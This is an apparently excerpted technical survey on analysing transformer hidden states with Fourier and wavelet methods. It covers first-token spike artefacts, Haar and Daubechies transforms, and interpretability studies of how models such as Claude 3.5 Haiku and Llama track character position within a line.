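When a spike is at the first token, the DCT puts about 82% of its energy in the lower half of the frequencies, although nothing in the text changes slowly. This happens because the DCT extends a signal with its mirror image at each end, which puts a second spike right beside the first. If the same spike were at the second token, only 39% of its energy would be in the lower half. The DFT gives 50% in both cases. A comparison of DCT spectra could therefore change just because one researcher adds a marker before the text and another doesn't.

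The distortion also varies with depth. Sun and colleagues traced the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to the MLP in the second of its 32 layers. The values persist through the residual connections until the MLP in layer 31 adds values that nearly cancel them. If the first token is included, the spectrum could therefore change sharply at layer 2 and again near the final layer, even if the hidden states of the other tokens vary as before.

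The obvious remedy is to leave out the first token, as Ning and colleagues often did before plotting hidden states. Leaving out only a special start marker is not enough, because when they gave LLaMA single tokens from its vocabulary without the marker, the vast majority produced very large hidden states. Later tokens can also produce spikes. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that combine full attention with a linear form that needs less compute. In the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", it found large spikes at "Summer" and at the first full stop. This is a single example, but *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that such spikes can occur at other tokens that carry little meaning.

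Another remedy, scaling every hidden state to length one, doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the first token's vector lies almost entirely in two coordinates of about equal magnitude. After scaling, each is about 0.7, while a typical coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector is about 0.016. Over 512 tokens, the first token still has about 80% of the energy in each of those two coordinates.

It is safer to find tokens with extreme values and replace those values with an average of their neighbours. This preserves the distances between the other tokens, whereas deleting a token from the middle of a text would shift everything after it. Researchers should then report the spectrum with and without the replacement, since a spike at a full stop may itself be an event of interest. Sun and colleagues found that rearranging the normalization steps can suppress massive activations without making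 the model worse at predicting text. The spikes therefore reflect the design of current transformers more than any slow structure in language.

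## How does a wavelet decomposition of a token sequence work?

A wavelet transform measures how much a signal changes at each scale and position. It developed from the windowed Fourier transform (also called the short-time Fourier transform), which Gabor introduced in 1946 to follow the changing frequencies of sounds. The windowed Fourier transform uses the same window width for all frequencies, while wavelets use narrow windows for fast changes and wide ones for slow changes. *Time Meets Frequency*, a chapter of Mallat's *A Wavelet Tour of Signal Processing* (2008), covers both methods.

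### From a fixed window to a stretched one

The windowed Fourier transform slides a window $g$ along the text. For each centre $u$ and each frequency $\omega$, it computes

$$S(u,\omega)=\sum_n x_n\, g(n-u)\, e^{-i\omega n}.$$

Here $\omega$ is an angle per token, so the wave has a period of $2\pi/\omega$ tokens. The coefficient depends mostly on tokens near $u$ and frequencies near $\omega$. To say how near, let $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviation of the building block's energy over the tokens and $\sigma_\omega$ that of its energy over the frequencies. The uncertainty principle limits the two together:

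$$\sigma_t\,\sigma_\omega \ge \tfrac12.$$

Only a Gaussian (bell-shaped) window reaches the limit. If such a window has $\sigma_t = 10$ tokens, then $\sigma_\omega$ is 0.05 radians per token at every frequency. A wave with a period of 200 tokens turns by 0.031 radians per token, so this window cannot distinguish it from a constant. For a wave with a period of 4 tokens, the window gives a very precise frequency, but the wave's position is uncertain by several cycles.

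A wavelet $\psi$ is a short wave whose average is zero. The transform compares the signal with copies of it, shifted to $u$ and stretched by a scale $s$:

$$\psi_{u,s}(n)=\frac{1}{\sqrt s}\,\psi\!\left(\frac{n-u}{s}\right).$$

Stretching multiplies $\sigma_t$ by $s$ and divides $\sigma_\omega$ by $s$. The table compares the ten-token window with the commonly used Gabor (or Morlet) wavelet, $\psi(t)=e^{-t^2/2}e^{5it}$. The ranges extend one standard deviation to each side.

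| Period of the wave | Window: place | Window: periods | Wavelet: place | Wavelet: periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | ±10 tokens | 3.9–4.1 | ±2.3 tokens | 3.5–4.7 |
| 20 tokens | ±10 tokens | 17–24 | ±11 tokens | 18–23 |
| 200 tokens | ±10 tokens | 77 and up | ±113 tokens | 175–233 |

The wavelet's frequency is always uncertain by about 14%, and its position by a little over half a period. This suits language if features that change quickly, such as part of speech, need an exact position and those that change slowly, such as topic, do not.

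### What the uncertainty principle forbids

The principle rules out a building block that covers a single token and a single frequency. The inequality above concerns functions of continuous time, but finite sequences obey a similar rule. If $s$ of a sequence's $N$ values are nonzero, and $f$ of its DFT coefficients are nonzero, then $sf \ge N$. The proof takes one line:

$$\max_k|X_k| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_n|x_n| \le \sqrt{\frac sN}\,\lVert x\rVert = \sqrt{\frac sN}\,\lVert X\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{sf}{N}}\,\max_k|X_k|.$$

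The equality in the middle is Parseval's theorem. A lone spike has $s = 1$, so it needs all $N$ frequencies.

The principle doesn't limit what we can know about a signal, because we have every value of a hidden state and a complete set of coefficients recovers all of them. Each coefficient covers a range of tokens, but several together can place an event at an exact token. A researcher can also choose how to make the trade-off, favoring precise positions, precise frequencies or, as with wavelets, a different balance at each scale.

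### The Haar transform

The simplest wavelet dates from 1910, when Haar built a basis from a function that is 1 on one half of an interval and −1 on the other. We can compute the transform from neighbouring tokens alone. For each pair of values, take a scaled sum and a scaled difference:

$$a=\frac{x_0+x_1}{\sqrt2},\qquad d=\frac{x_0-x_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The decomposition then keeps the differences and repeats the step on the sums until one sum remains. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ conserves energy, since $a^2+d^2=x_0^2+x_1^2$. Some papers, such as *Wavelet GPT* (Verma, 2024), divide by 2 instead, which gives ordinary averages but changes the energy.

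Take the text of eight tokens that ends with a three-token quotation, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1:

| Tokens per block | Scaled sums | Scaled differences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.707, 1.414 | 0, 0, −0.707, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1.5 | 0, −0.5 |
| 8 | 1.061 | −1.061 |

The transform consists of the final sum and the seven differences. Four of these eight numbers are nonzero: 1.061, −1.061, −0.5 and −0.707. Their squares add up to 3, the energy of the signal.

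The differences locate the jump step by step. The value −1.061 compares tokens 0–3 with tokens 4–7 and is negative because the second half is higher. Within that half, −0.5 shows that tokens 6 and 7 together are higher than tokens 4 and 5. The value −0.707 compares token 4 with token 5, and every other pair has a difference of zero, so the jump lies between those two tokens. The magnitudes of the DFT coefficients do not show where the jump is.

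Each difference is the dot product of the signal with a building block such as $(0,0,0,0,1,1,-1,-1)/2$. These blocks form a local basis because each is zero outside one stretch of the text. Each block also sums to zero, so a signal that is constant over that stretch gives a difference of zero. As Mallat explains, large Haar coefficients at fine scales therefore occur only near sharp transitions. The inverse transform starts from the last row and recovers each pair as $(a+d)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-d)/\sqrt2$. A text of $N$ tokens needs $N-1$ such pairs.

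If the quotation moves to the start of the text, the differences keep their sizes but appear in other blocks with the opposite sign. The Haar coefficients thus distinguish two texts that have the same DFT power spectrum. If we add up the energy at each scale and discard the positions, we can no longer tell these two texts apart. With the quotation at either end, the blocks of 8, 4 and 2 tokens have total energies of 1.125, 0.25 and 0.5. With the quotation at tokens 3 to 5, the totals are 0.125, 1.25 and 0.5. Moving the same quotation changes the totals, so they are as misleading as the DCT's energies were for the same move.

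### Jumps and steady waves

A text of 512 tokens takes nine rounds of pairing, because $512=2^9$. In each round, a single step lies inside at most one block, and the other blocks are constant, so their differences are zero. The step therefore needs at most nine differences and the final sum, which makes ten coefficients. If the new level begins at token $m$, and $2^r$ is the largest power of two that divides $m$, the step needs $10-r$ coefficients. For example, a step at an odd-numbered token needs ten, and a step at token 256 needs two. These coefficients reproduce the step exactly, whereas about fifty DCT waves still leave a noticeable error.

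Many models produce very large values at the first token. This spike spreads over every DCT coefficient, but a spike at any one of 512 tokens affects only ten Haar coefficients and leaves the other 502 unchanged.

Many jumps reduce the advantage. If a coordinate steps to a new level 30 times in 512 tokens, about once per 17-token sentence, it needs up to 152 coefficients. That is fewer than 30 × 9 = 270 because several jumps share the larger blocks.

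The comparison reverses for a steady cosine, which needs fewer DFT coefficients than Haar coefficients. Over eight tokens, one cycle has the values 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71. The DFT represents it with two coefficients, while the Haar transform needs seven, because only the final sum is zero. Over 512 tokens, a cosine with a period of 32 that starts at a crest still needs only two DFT coefficients, but 496 of its 512 Haar coefficients are nonzero. If we move it half a token earlier, it matches one of the DCT's own waves and needs a single DCT coefficient, but 480 Haar coefficients are still nonzero. A Haar transform would therefore describe the helix in GPT-2's position table poorly. Mallat calls the search for one ideal transform for all signals hopeless. These two cases illustrate the difficulty, since a basis that matches jumps must describe smooth waves as many small jumps.

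### Longer wavelets

The Haar transform needs many nonzero coefficients to represent even a straight ramp. If a coordinate rises by one per token, every pair has a difference coefficient of −0.707, and the coefficients for larger blocks are nonzero too. Rebuilding the ramp from the larger blocks alone gives a staircase.

Smoother wavelets avoid this, but mathematicians doubted for a time that they could form an orthonormal basis, a set of building blocks that have length one and are at right angles to each other. According to Mallat, Meyer tried to prove that they could not, but instead constructed a family of smooth wavelets that did. Daubechies (1988), in *Orthonormal Bases of Compactly Supported Wavelets*, then built smooth wavelets that are also zero outside a finite interval. The smoothness of these wavelets increases in proportion to their width.

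The shortest Daubechies wavelet after Haar's computes its finest differences from four neighbouring values, with the weights

$$-0.129,\quad -0.224,\quad 0.837,\quad -0.483.$$

These weights sum to zero, as Haar's do, so they give zero on a constant sequence. They also give zero on any straight line. For the values 5, 6, 7, 8, for example, the weighted values sum to zero apart from rounding. In mathematical terms, the wavelet has two vanishing moments, while Haar's has one, and each further vanishing moment requires two more weights.

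Such a wavelet would suit a coordinate that rises steadily through each sentence and resets at the next. Away from the ends of the text, its fine-scale coefficients are zero inside each sentence and nonzero around each reset. But its building blocks overlap, so a jump can affect up to three coefficients at each scale instead of one, which makes the jump harder to locate.

### The continuous wavelet transform

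The Haar and Daubechies transforms produce as many coefficients as there are tokens. The continuous wavelet transform instead evaluates

$$W(u,s)=\sum_n x_n\,\frac{1}{\sqrt s}\,\psi^*\!\left(\frac{n-u}{s}\right)$$

at every token $u$ and at closely spaced scales $s$, where the star denotes the complex conjugate. Software typically divides each doubling of scale into several steps. With eight steps per doubling, the periods between 16 and 32 tokens are about 17.4, 19.0, 20.7, 22.6, 24.7, 26.9 and 29.3. A plot of $|W(u,s)|^2$, with place along one axis and scale along the other, is a scalogram.

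Real wavelets make jumps easiest to see in the plot. One example is the "Mexican hat", which has a central peak with a dip on either side. In *Time Meets Frequency*, a jump produces a cone of large coefficients that narrows toward the jump as the scale decreases. Complex wavelets, such as the one in the first table, are better for oscillations because they separate a wave's strength from the position of its crests.

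A scalogram contains much less evidence than its size suggests. For 512 tokens, seven doublings of scale and eight steps per doubling, it has 28,672 coefficients, all computed from 512 values. Neighbouring coefficients are largely redundant because their wavelets overlap, so a large bright patch may reflect one event.

In *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026) use a real Morlet wavelet along the depth axis. They chose the continuous transform because, in their view, the discrete one does not localize energy along a signal. The eight-token example shows that the discrete transform does localize energy, although its positions are farther apart at larger scales.

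### The ends of the text

A wide wavelet near the first or last token extends beyond the text, so the researcher has to supply the missing values. *Time Meets Frequency* treats the signal as periodic, which can create the same false jump as in a DFT. Chakrabarti and colleagues repeat the first and last values outward, which avoids the jump but adds flat stretches that the model never produced.

The affected region, known as the cone of influence, widens with the scale. For a period of 100 tokens, the Morlet wavelet in the table has a scale of about 80, and its window is still at 14% of its peak height 160 tokens (two scales) from the centre. In a 512-token text, fewer than 200 tokens are at least that far from both ends. Studying paragraph-length patterns therefore requires texts much longer than a paragraph.

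Haar blocks fit exactly into a text whose length is a power of two. A text of 300 tokens has to be cut to 256 or extended to 512, and padding it with zeros adds a jump at the end of the text unless the last value is zero.

### Keeping the analysis left-to-right

Wavelets can mix later tokens into earlier ones, just as a whole-text DCT does. For example, the Haar difference for tokens 4–7 depends on token 7. Verma points out that rebuilding a smoothed signal from wavelet coefficients has the same problem. Verma instead uses trailing averages, a type of causal filter, with window lengths that double from 2 to 512.

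We can make a trailing version of the Haar difference in the same way:

$$D_L(n)=\frac1L\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}x_{n-j}-\frac1L\sum_{j=L}^{2L-1}x_{n-j}.$$

This takes the average of the latest $L$ tokens and subtracts the average of the $L$ tokens before them. For the eight-token signal and $L = 2$, its values at tokens 3 to 7 are 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The peak is at token 6, one token after the quotation begins. Like other causal filters, this one responds late. The delay is $L-1$ tokens, so a difference with $L = 64$ peaks 63 tokens after the step.

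Verma keeps only the averages. Subtracting the average over $2L$ tokens from the average over $L$ would give half of $D_L$, but Verma's model assigns each coordinate a single window length, so it never computes both averages for the same coordinate. Verma also fills the missing tokens before the start with zeros. With a window of eight tokens, the average of a coordinate that is always 1 therefore climbs from 0.125 to 1 over the first eight tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens available, instead of by eight, would keep the average at 1.

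### Moving the text by one token

The discrete transform depends heavily on how events line up with its grid of blocks. If the quotation in the eight-token example begins one token earlier, the signal is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The jump now falls between the two halves, so only two coefficients are nonzero (1.414 and −1.414) instead of four. Adding a start marker to a text could therefore change the coefficients substantially even if every other hidden state stayed the same.

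Shifting a wave also changes how its energy is divided among block sizes. A cosine with a period of 32 tokens that begins at a crest has about 81% of its energy in Haar blocks of 16 tokens and less than 1% in blocks of 32. Shifting it by eight tokens, a quarter of a cycle, swaps the two shares. *Wavelet Bases*, another chapter of Mallat's textbook, explains that an approximation by blocks of $2^j$ tokens is invariant only to shifts by multiples of $2^j$. A shift of eight tokens therefore moves the coefficients of blocks of 2, 4 and 8 to new places without changing those blocks' shares of the energy, but it changes the values of the coefficients of larger blocks.

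The grid also affects filtering. Suppose we remove the smallest coefficient, −0.5, from the original example. The last four tokens change from 0, 1, 1, 1 to 0.25, 1.25, 0.75, 0.75, while the first four stay at zero. This ripple is local, unlike the ringing of a DCT filter, but its size depends on where the jump falls. Coifman and Donoho observed in *Translation-Invariant De-Noising* (1995) that a jump halfway through a signal causes almost no ripple under Haar filtering, while a jump a third of the way through causes a considerable one.

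They first considered shifting each signal to its best alignment, but the best shift for one jump can be the worst for another, which would be a common problem in a text with many sentences. So they shifted the signal by every possible amount, filtered each copy, shifted it back and averaged the results. This is equivalent to an undecimated wavelet transform, which computes differences starting at every token instead of only at the edges of the blocks. For 512 tokens and nine scales, it produces 4,608 differences instead of 511. The extra differences are redundant, so the same caution applies as for a scalogram. The shifts also wrap around the end of the text, so the method does not remove edge effects.

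### Choosing scales and a wavelet

An undecimated transform still uses scales that are powers of two, so it splits the energy of a pattern that repeats about every 20 tokens between blocks of 16 and 32 tokens. The split changes if the period changes slightly. The continuous transform reduces this problem by adding scales in between.

The choice of wavelet remains, and it can change the result considerably. Coifman and Donoho added noise to four artificial signals of 2,048 samples and removed it again by shrinking the wavelet coefficients and setting small ones to zero. They compared Haar's wavelet with a smoother one that has eight vanishing moments. The table gives the remaining error, so lower is better:

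| Signal | Smooth wavelet | Haar | Smooth, averaged over shifts | Haar, averaged over shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat stretches with jumps | 42.7 | 29.8 | 38.3 | 21.8 |
| Narrow peaks | 45.4 | 55.6 | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Sine wave with two jumps | 13.1 | 27.5 | 12.9 | 10.2 |
| Oscillation that slows down | 24.2 | 49.2 | 20.6 | 33.2 |

With the ordinary transform, Haar is better only for the signal made of flat stretches. After averaging over shifts, it is also better for the sine wave with jumps and about equal for the peaks. Part of Haar's apparent disadvantage therefore came from the grid rather than the shape of the wavelet.

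Theory does not determine which wavelet to use for hidden states. *Wavelet-Based Positional Representation for Long Context* (Oka, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Haar's wavelet may be too simple for natural language. That is plausible for coordinates that drift or oscillate, but a coordinate that switches on inside a quotation has the shape that Haar's wavelet fits best. A researcher who tries several wavelets and reports only the clearest picture may mistake the shape of the wavelet for a property of the model.

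## How do models keep track of position within a line of text?

Many of language models' training texts, such as old emails, court rulings and source code, have a fixed line width, so a new line starts before any word that would not fit. To predict such a newline, a model needs to know how many characters the current line contains. This count restarts at every newline, so it is a position relative to an event, which waves over the token index describe poorly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2025, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the count. The study averages hidden states over all tokens with the same character count, so any waves it finds are over the character count rather than the token index.

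### The task

The Anthropic team removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicts the newlines with high probability at every width. The input does not state the width, and the model receives tokens as ID numbers, which do not show how many characters each token has.

In one example from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51 with the space, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it brings the line to only 46. The model therefore has to combine the character count, the line width and the length of a word it has not yet written.

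### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe can predict the character count from the hidden states after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, meaning that its predictions account for 98.5% of the variance in the count. However, the average layer-2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 lie along a curve rather than a straight line. In a PCA of these averages, six components capture 95% of the variance. The averages trace a curve like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

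*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* gives two reasons why a curve is more useful than a line. The first, also suggested for GPT-2's helix, is that normalization rules out a long line, while a curve has room for many distinct positions. The second is that an attention head can rotate one count onto another along a curve, whereas linear operations on a single dimension can only rescale or shift it.

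Several attention heads combine to produce this curve. Each of those in the first layer adds a vector along nearly a single direction, and the sum of their outputs bends as the count grows. Five of these first-layer heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

The team also found the character count with a crosscoder, a network related to the sparse autoencoder. Both learn to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. This crosscoder's dictionary has 10 million features, and ten of them track the character count. Each is active over one range of counts, and the ranges overlap, so two features are active for most counts. For example, one covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows. The team compares the features to place cells, neurons that fire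 when an animal is in a particular place. Rebuilding the hidden states from these ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the direction of each feature.

Two interventions test whether the model uses this subspace. When the team deleted the leading components from one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. Deleting random subspaces of the same size served as the comparison. The second intervention changed the count in the aluminum example. With $\mu_c$ for the average hidden state at count $c$, the team replaced the hidden state $h$ at the last token by

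$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

and made a matching change at the token before it. Changing only the six-dimensional part, in three adjacent layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace. But both interventions act on the subspace as a whole, so they don't show whether the model treats the curve inside it as a set of waves or as a row of places.

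### Comparing the count with the line width

The hidden state at each newline token contains the width of the line that it ends. Certain attention heads, which the team calls boundary heads, compare this width with the current count. The query depends on the count $i$ and the key at the newline depends on the width $k$. The head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that the dot product is largest when

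$$k = i + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small offset. The head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is nearly full, and the same weights work for many line widths.

A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining room precisely. One head's output, for example, is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets. In one layer, the first head's output changes most from 0 to 10 and from 15 to 20 characters left, the second's from 10 to 20, and the third's from 5 to 15. The sum of their outputs forms a curve that separates all these character counts, and two components capture 92% of its variance. Deleting the plane spanned by these components, or swapping the values in it, again affected the newline predictions.

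Late in the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a boundary computed from the averages scored an AUC of 0.91. Given one token that should be followed by a newline and one that should not, it ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model predicts the wrong next word.

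The account also led to a prediction about when the model would fail. In records of code changes, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend instead to "@@", which marks a boundary there. In the aluminum example, the model had predicted a line break with a probability of 0.79. Inserting "@@" drew attention away from the newline and disrupted that prediction. Of the 180 two-character strings the team tried, most had a moderate effect, and the few that did serious damage were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the newline also tended to change the prediction more. This supports the account of what the heads do, although it doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve.

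### Why the similarities ring

Neighbouring counts have similar vectors. As counts get further apart, the similarity becomes negative, then positive again, a pattern that the team calls ringing. Ringing appears in the averages, in the weights of probes for the count and in the directions of the ten features.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* derives the pattern from a shortage of dimensions. Suppose that $N$ counts lie on a circle and that each should be similar to its close neighbours and unrelated to all others. With $N$ dimensions this is easy. With only five, the best approximation keeps the five largest eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. As with token positions, its eigenvectors are waves, so what remains is the constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. For two counts a distance $r$ apart, the similarity becomes

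$$\hat g(r) = \frac1N\big[\lambda_0 + 2\lambda_1\cos\theta + 2\lambda_2\cos 2\theta\big], \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi r}{N}.$$

If the desired peak is narrow, the three eigenvalues are nearly equal. Dividing by $\hat g(0)$ then gives a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}.$$

For 150 counts, this has the following values:

| Distance between counts | 0 | 15 | 30 | 44 | 60 | 75 |
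|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

These ripples, like those around a filtered edge, come from the missing high-frequency waves. More dimensions allow a narrower peak. In Haiku, the peak narrows and the ripples grow higher over the first few layers.

However, ringing can appear even when nothing computes with waves. In a simulation, the team placed 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others, and let them move. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarities between its points ring twice. Any process that packs many distinguishable positions into few dimensions may produce this result.

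A single rotation can slide a curve made of sines and cosines along itself, as in a position code, but it can't do this to the simulated curve. The boundary heads need something close to this property, since their offset has to work at many line widths. If a matrix $M$ moves every count exactly one step, then $v_i = M^i v_0$, and the coordinates of such a curve are generally sums of waves and exponentials. This is the best argument for describing Haiku's curve with waves. But a boundary head works as long as its dot product peaks in roughly the right place, even if the sliding is inexact and the offset drifts along the line.

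### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the analysis on models whose weights are public, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the layer where a linear probe predicts the count best, and the share of variance that the first three components of the averages capture there:

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components (%) |
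|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1 |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8 |

Model size alone does not explain the differences. Pythia 410M predicts 63.8% of newlines correctly, while GPT-2-XL, several times larger, predicts 19.7%. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more, particularly how much wrapped text they contain. The share of variance is highest in Gemma 3 4B, where the probe does badly, so it is a poor guide to precision.

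These results resemble Haiku's, except that the count is clearest in later layers and three components capture about as much variance as six do in Haiku. Using a single line width makes the averages harder to interpret. If every line has about 150 characters, a count of 100 always means that about 50 are left, so a code for the number of characters left would look just like a code for the count.

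T-Tech also looked for position-tuned features in public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2. Some features have hill-shaped responses, including one in Llama that peaks near character 62 and one in Gemma that peaks near 69. In each model, the peaks of the twenty features that vary most with position span almost the whole line. Automatic descriptions of these features often don't mention position, so a researcher relying on them could overlook the features. The selected features together closely reproduce the curve of averages in Llama and Gemma, but the match is weaker in GPT-2, where the responses are also less clean.

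Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the curve. Deleting the first three components at layer 5 increased the average error in line break position from 7.6 to 22.5 characters for 150-character lines, while deleting random directions had no effect. This agrees with the result for Haiku.

A larger Llama model uses a similar comparison for other kinds of length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in layer 18 respond most strongly at different distances from the end. The same heads are active when the model has to infer a length, for example from several random strings of equal length in one text. Replacing the hidden states at the strings' closing marks with those from a text with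 shorter strings usually made the model expect the next string to end at about the shorter length. In these heads, the keys for target lengths and the queries for current positions lie on matching curves, and their similarities show ringing. The study extends the Anthropic finding to a different model and different tasks, but it is not a fully independent replication because Gurnee and Ameisen worked on both.

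### Waves or a row of places?

The curve in Haiku can be described in two ways. In one, each count is a combination of a few waves that extend over the whole line. In the other, features mark successive stretches of the line, and the model uses the active ones to determine the count. We can't tell which description is right from the averages alone, because both fit the same curve.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* reports that Fourier components explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. This supports a description in terms of waves, but a few slow waves fit any smooth curve well. The study does not report how much variance the same number of broad local bumps would explain.

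The helix in the open models is even weaker evidence, because it makes only about one turn. T-Tech fitted a period of about 155 for Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, close to the line width of 150. It gives the period in tokens, although its positions are in characters. In Llama, the average rotation is 1.94° per character, or about 289° over the line, which is less than a full circle. Smoothness alone can produce a single turn in a PCA plot, so these fits don't establish that the models have a wave with a period of 155 characters.

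The case for local features has a similar weakness, since a sparse autoencoder can produce local features from a pure wave. Suppose that the hidden state is the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and that $\theta$ goes once around the circle in 155 characters. A typical feature measures how far the state points in some direction $\varphi$ and is zero below a threshold:

$$f(\theta) = \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(\theta - \varphi) - \tfrac12\big).$$

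This feature is active only within 60° of $\varphi$, a stretch of about 52 characters. Several such features in different directions would cover the line as the features in Haiku do, although the underlying state consists of one sine and one cosine.

Real sparse autoencoders behave in much this way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained several types on Llama 3.1 8B and examined curves for concepts such as years, temperatures and days of the week. The autoencoders spread each curve over many overlapping features, most of them active on only part of it, although in principle a handful of features active together could span the curve's subspace. Many of the features for years were active once every ten years, following the last digit. Sparse training therefore does not hide every repetition, so the single peaks in the character-count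 features suggest that their curve does not return to the same place within a line.

The number and width of the features might also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that an autoencoder can slightly lower its training loss on a simple circle by covering it with more features, each active less often. But in Haiku, the Anthropic team found very similar stretches, including the gradual widening, with dictionaries of different sizes. This makes the division less arbitrary, though all the dictionaries used the same kind of training and could share its bias. There was also some splitting, with three features covering roughly the same counts, 20 to 45. One is active at all line widths, another mainly on long lines and the third mainly near the end of the line.

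The features support a local description of position, but not specifically a wavelet one. Each feature is active over a stretch of the line, and these stretches are narrow early in the line and wider later. This widening is evidence against ordinary Fourier waves, which are the same in every part of the line. If the stretches grew in proportion to the count, similarity would depend on the ratio of two counts, and waves over the logarithm of the count would fit better. The widening isn't particularly strong evidence for wavelets either, because a wavelet basis has both narrow and wide building blocks at every place. The features are also active in one direction only, while a wavelet has positive and negative parts that cancel.

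### Experiments that could separate the two

A wave with a fixed period should continue on longer lines. In a partial test of this by Todd and colleagues, an ideal helix with a period of 155 characters accounted for 69% of the variance in Llama's helix coordinates for counts from 20 to 150. When they extended the range to 300, this fell to 18%, because the curve did not turn a second time in those three dimensions. It may do so in other dimensions, and long lines may be too rare in training for the model to represent them well. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a single repeating wave.

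It would also help to repeat the PCA with lines of up to, say, 80, 150 and 300 characters. If the period always matches the longest count, it probably comes from the choice of range, whereas a period that stays at 155 would be much better evidence of a wave in the model. Each range should include several line widths, so that the character count and the space left on the line can vary separately.

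The most direct test would remove one part of the code at a time. If the model computes with waves, removing one should cause errors all along the line. If it uses a separate feature for each stretch of counts, removing the feature for counts 45 to 65 should mainly affect line breaks near those counts. Todd and colleagues came close to the first half of this test. They trained probes for the sine, the cosine and the count, then deleted the three directions the probes used. This had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters but increased the error on longer ones. The deletion may have left much of the wave in place, because the directions from which a probe reads a quantity can differ from those in which the hidden states vary, so the result doesn't show that Llama can do without the helix on ordinary lines.

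Their fine-tuning experiments also support the helix only modestly. Training Llama to move its hidden states toward an ideal helix, without training it to predict newlines, reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training the states to encode the count as a single number reduced it nearly as much, to 7.9. Copying just the helix coordinates from the improved model into the original one reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from changes outside those three dimensions.

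## Do attention heads behave like wavelets?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several attention heads measure the space left on a line, each most precisely over a different range. In *Beyond Position*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue much more broadly that the heads of models that use RoPE specialize in different scales and together work like a wavelet transform. Their evidence comes from attention patterns, not hidden states, so the hidden states need not contain wavelets even if the claim is right.

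In RoPE, a fast rotation separates neighbouring tokens well but soon repeats, while a slow one can span a long text but hardly distinguishes neighbours. Ruscio and colleagues treat this as a weakness, compare it to the uncertainty principle, and propose that training compensates by giving different heads different scales. But RoPE already gives every head both fast and slow rotations, so no head is limited to one speed. Ruscio and colleagues credit the limitation to Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), whose main concern in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* is instead that even the slow rotations eventually turn too far in a very long text.

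Ruscio and colleagues analyzed seven RoPE models on 500 Wikipedia sequences. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Pythia families and had 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. They treated each head's attention weights as a signal over the tokens, then computed its power spectrum with a DFT and its wavelet coefficients with the Daubechies-2 wavelet, which has four weights at its finest scale.

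An attention matrix has one row per query token, and the paper doesn't explain how the matrix becomes a single signal. The method matters because the DFT used a Hann window, which fades to zero at both ends of the signal. If the signal is the last token's row in a text of 512 tokens, the window multiplies the weight on the preceding token by about 0.00004. The spectrum of a head that attends almost entirely to the preceding token would then reflect its small weights on other tokens.

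### Measures that random weights would pass

In Pythia 12B, Ruscio and colleagues found 60–80% of the power in a low band (periods above 8 tokens), 15–25% in a middle band (2.7 to 8 tokens) and 5–15% in a high band (2 to 2.7 tokens). They interpret this division as multi-resolution processing.

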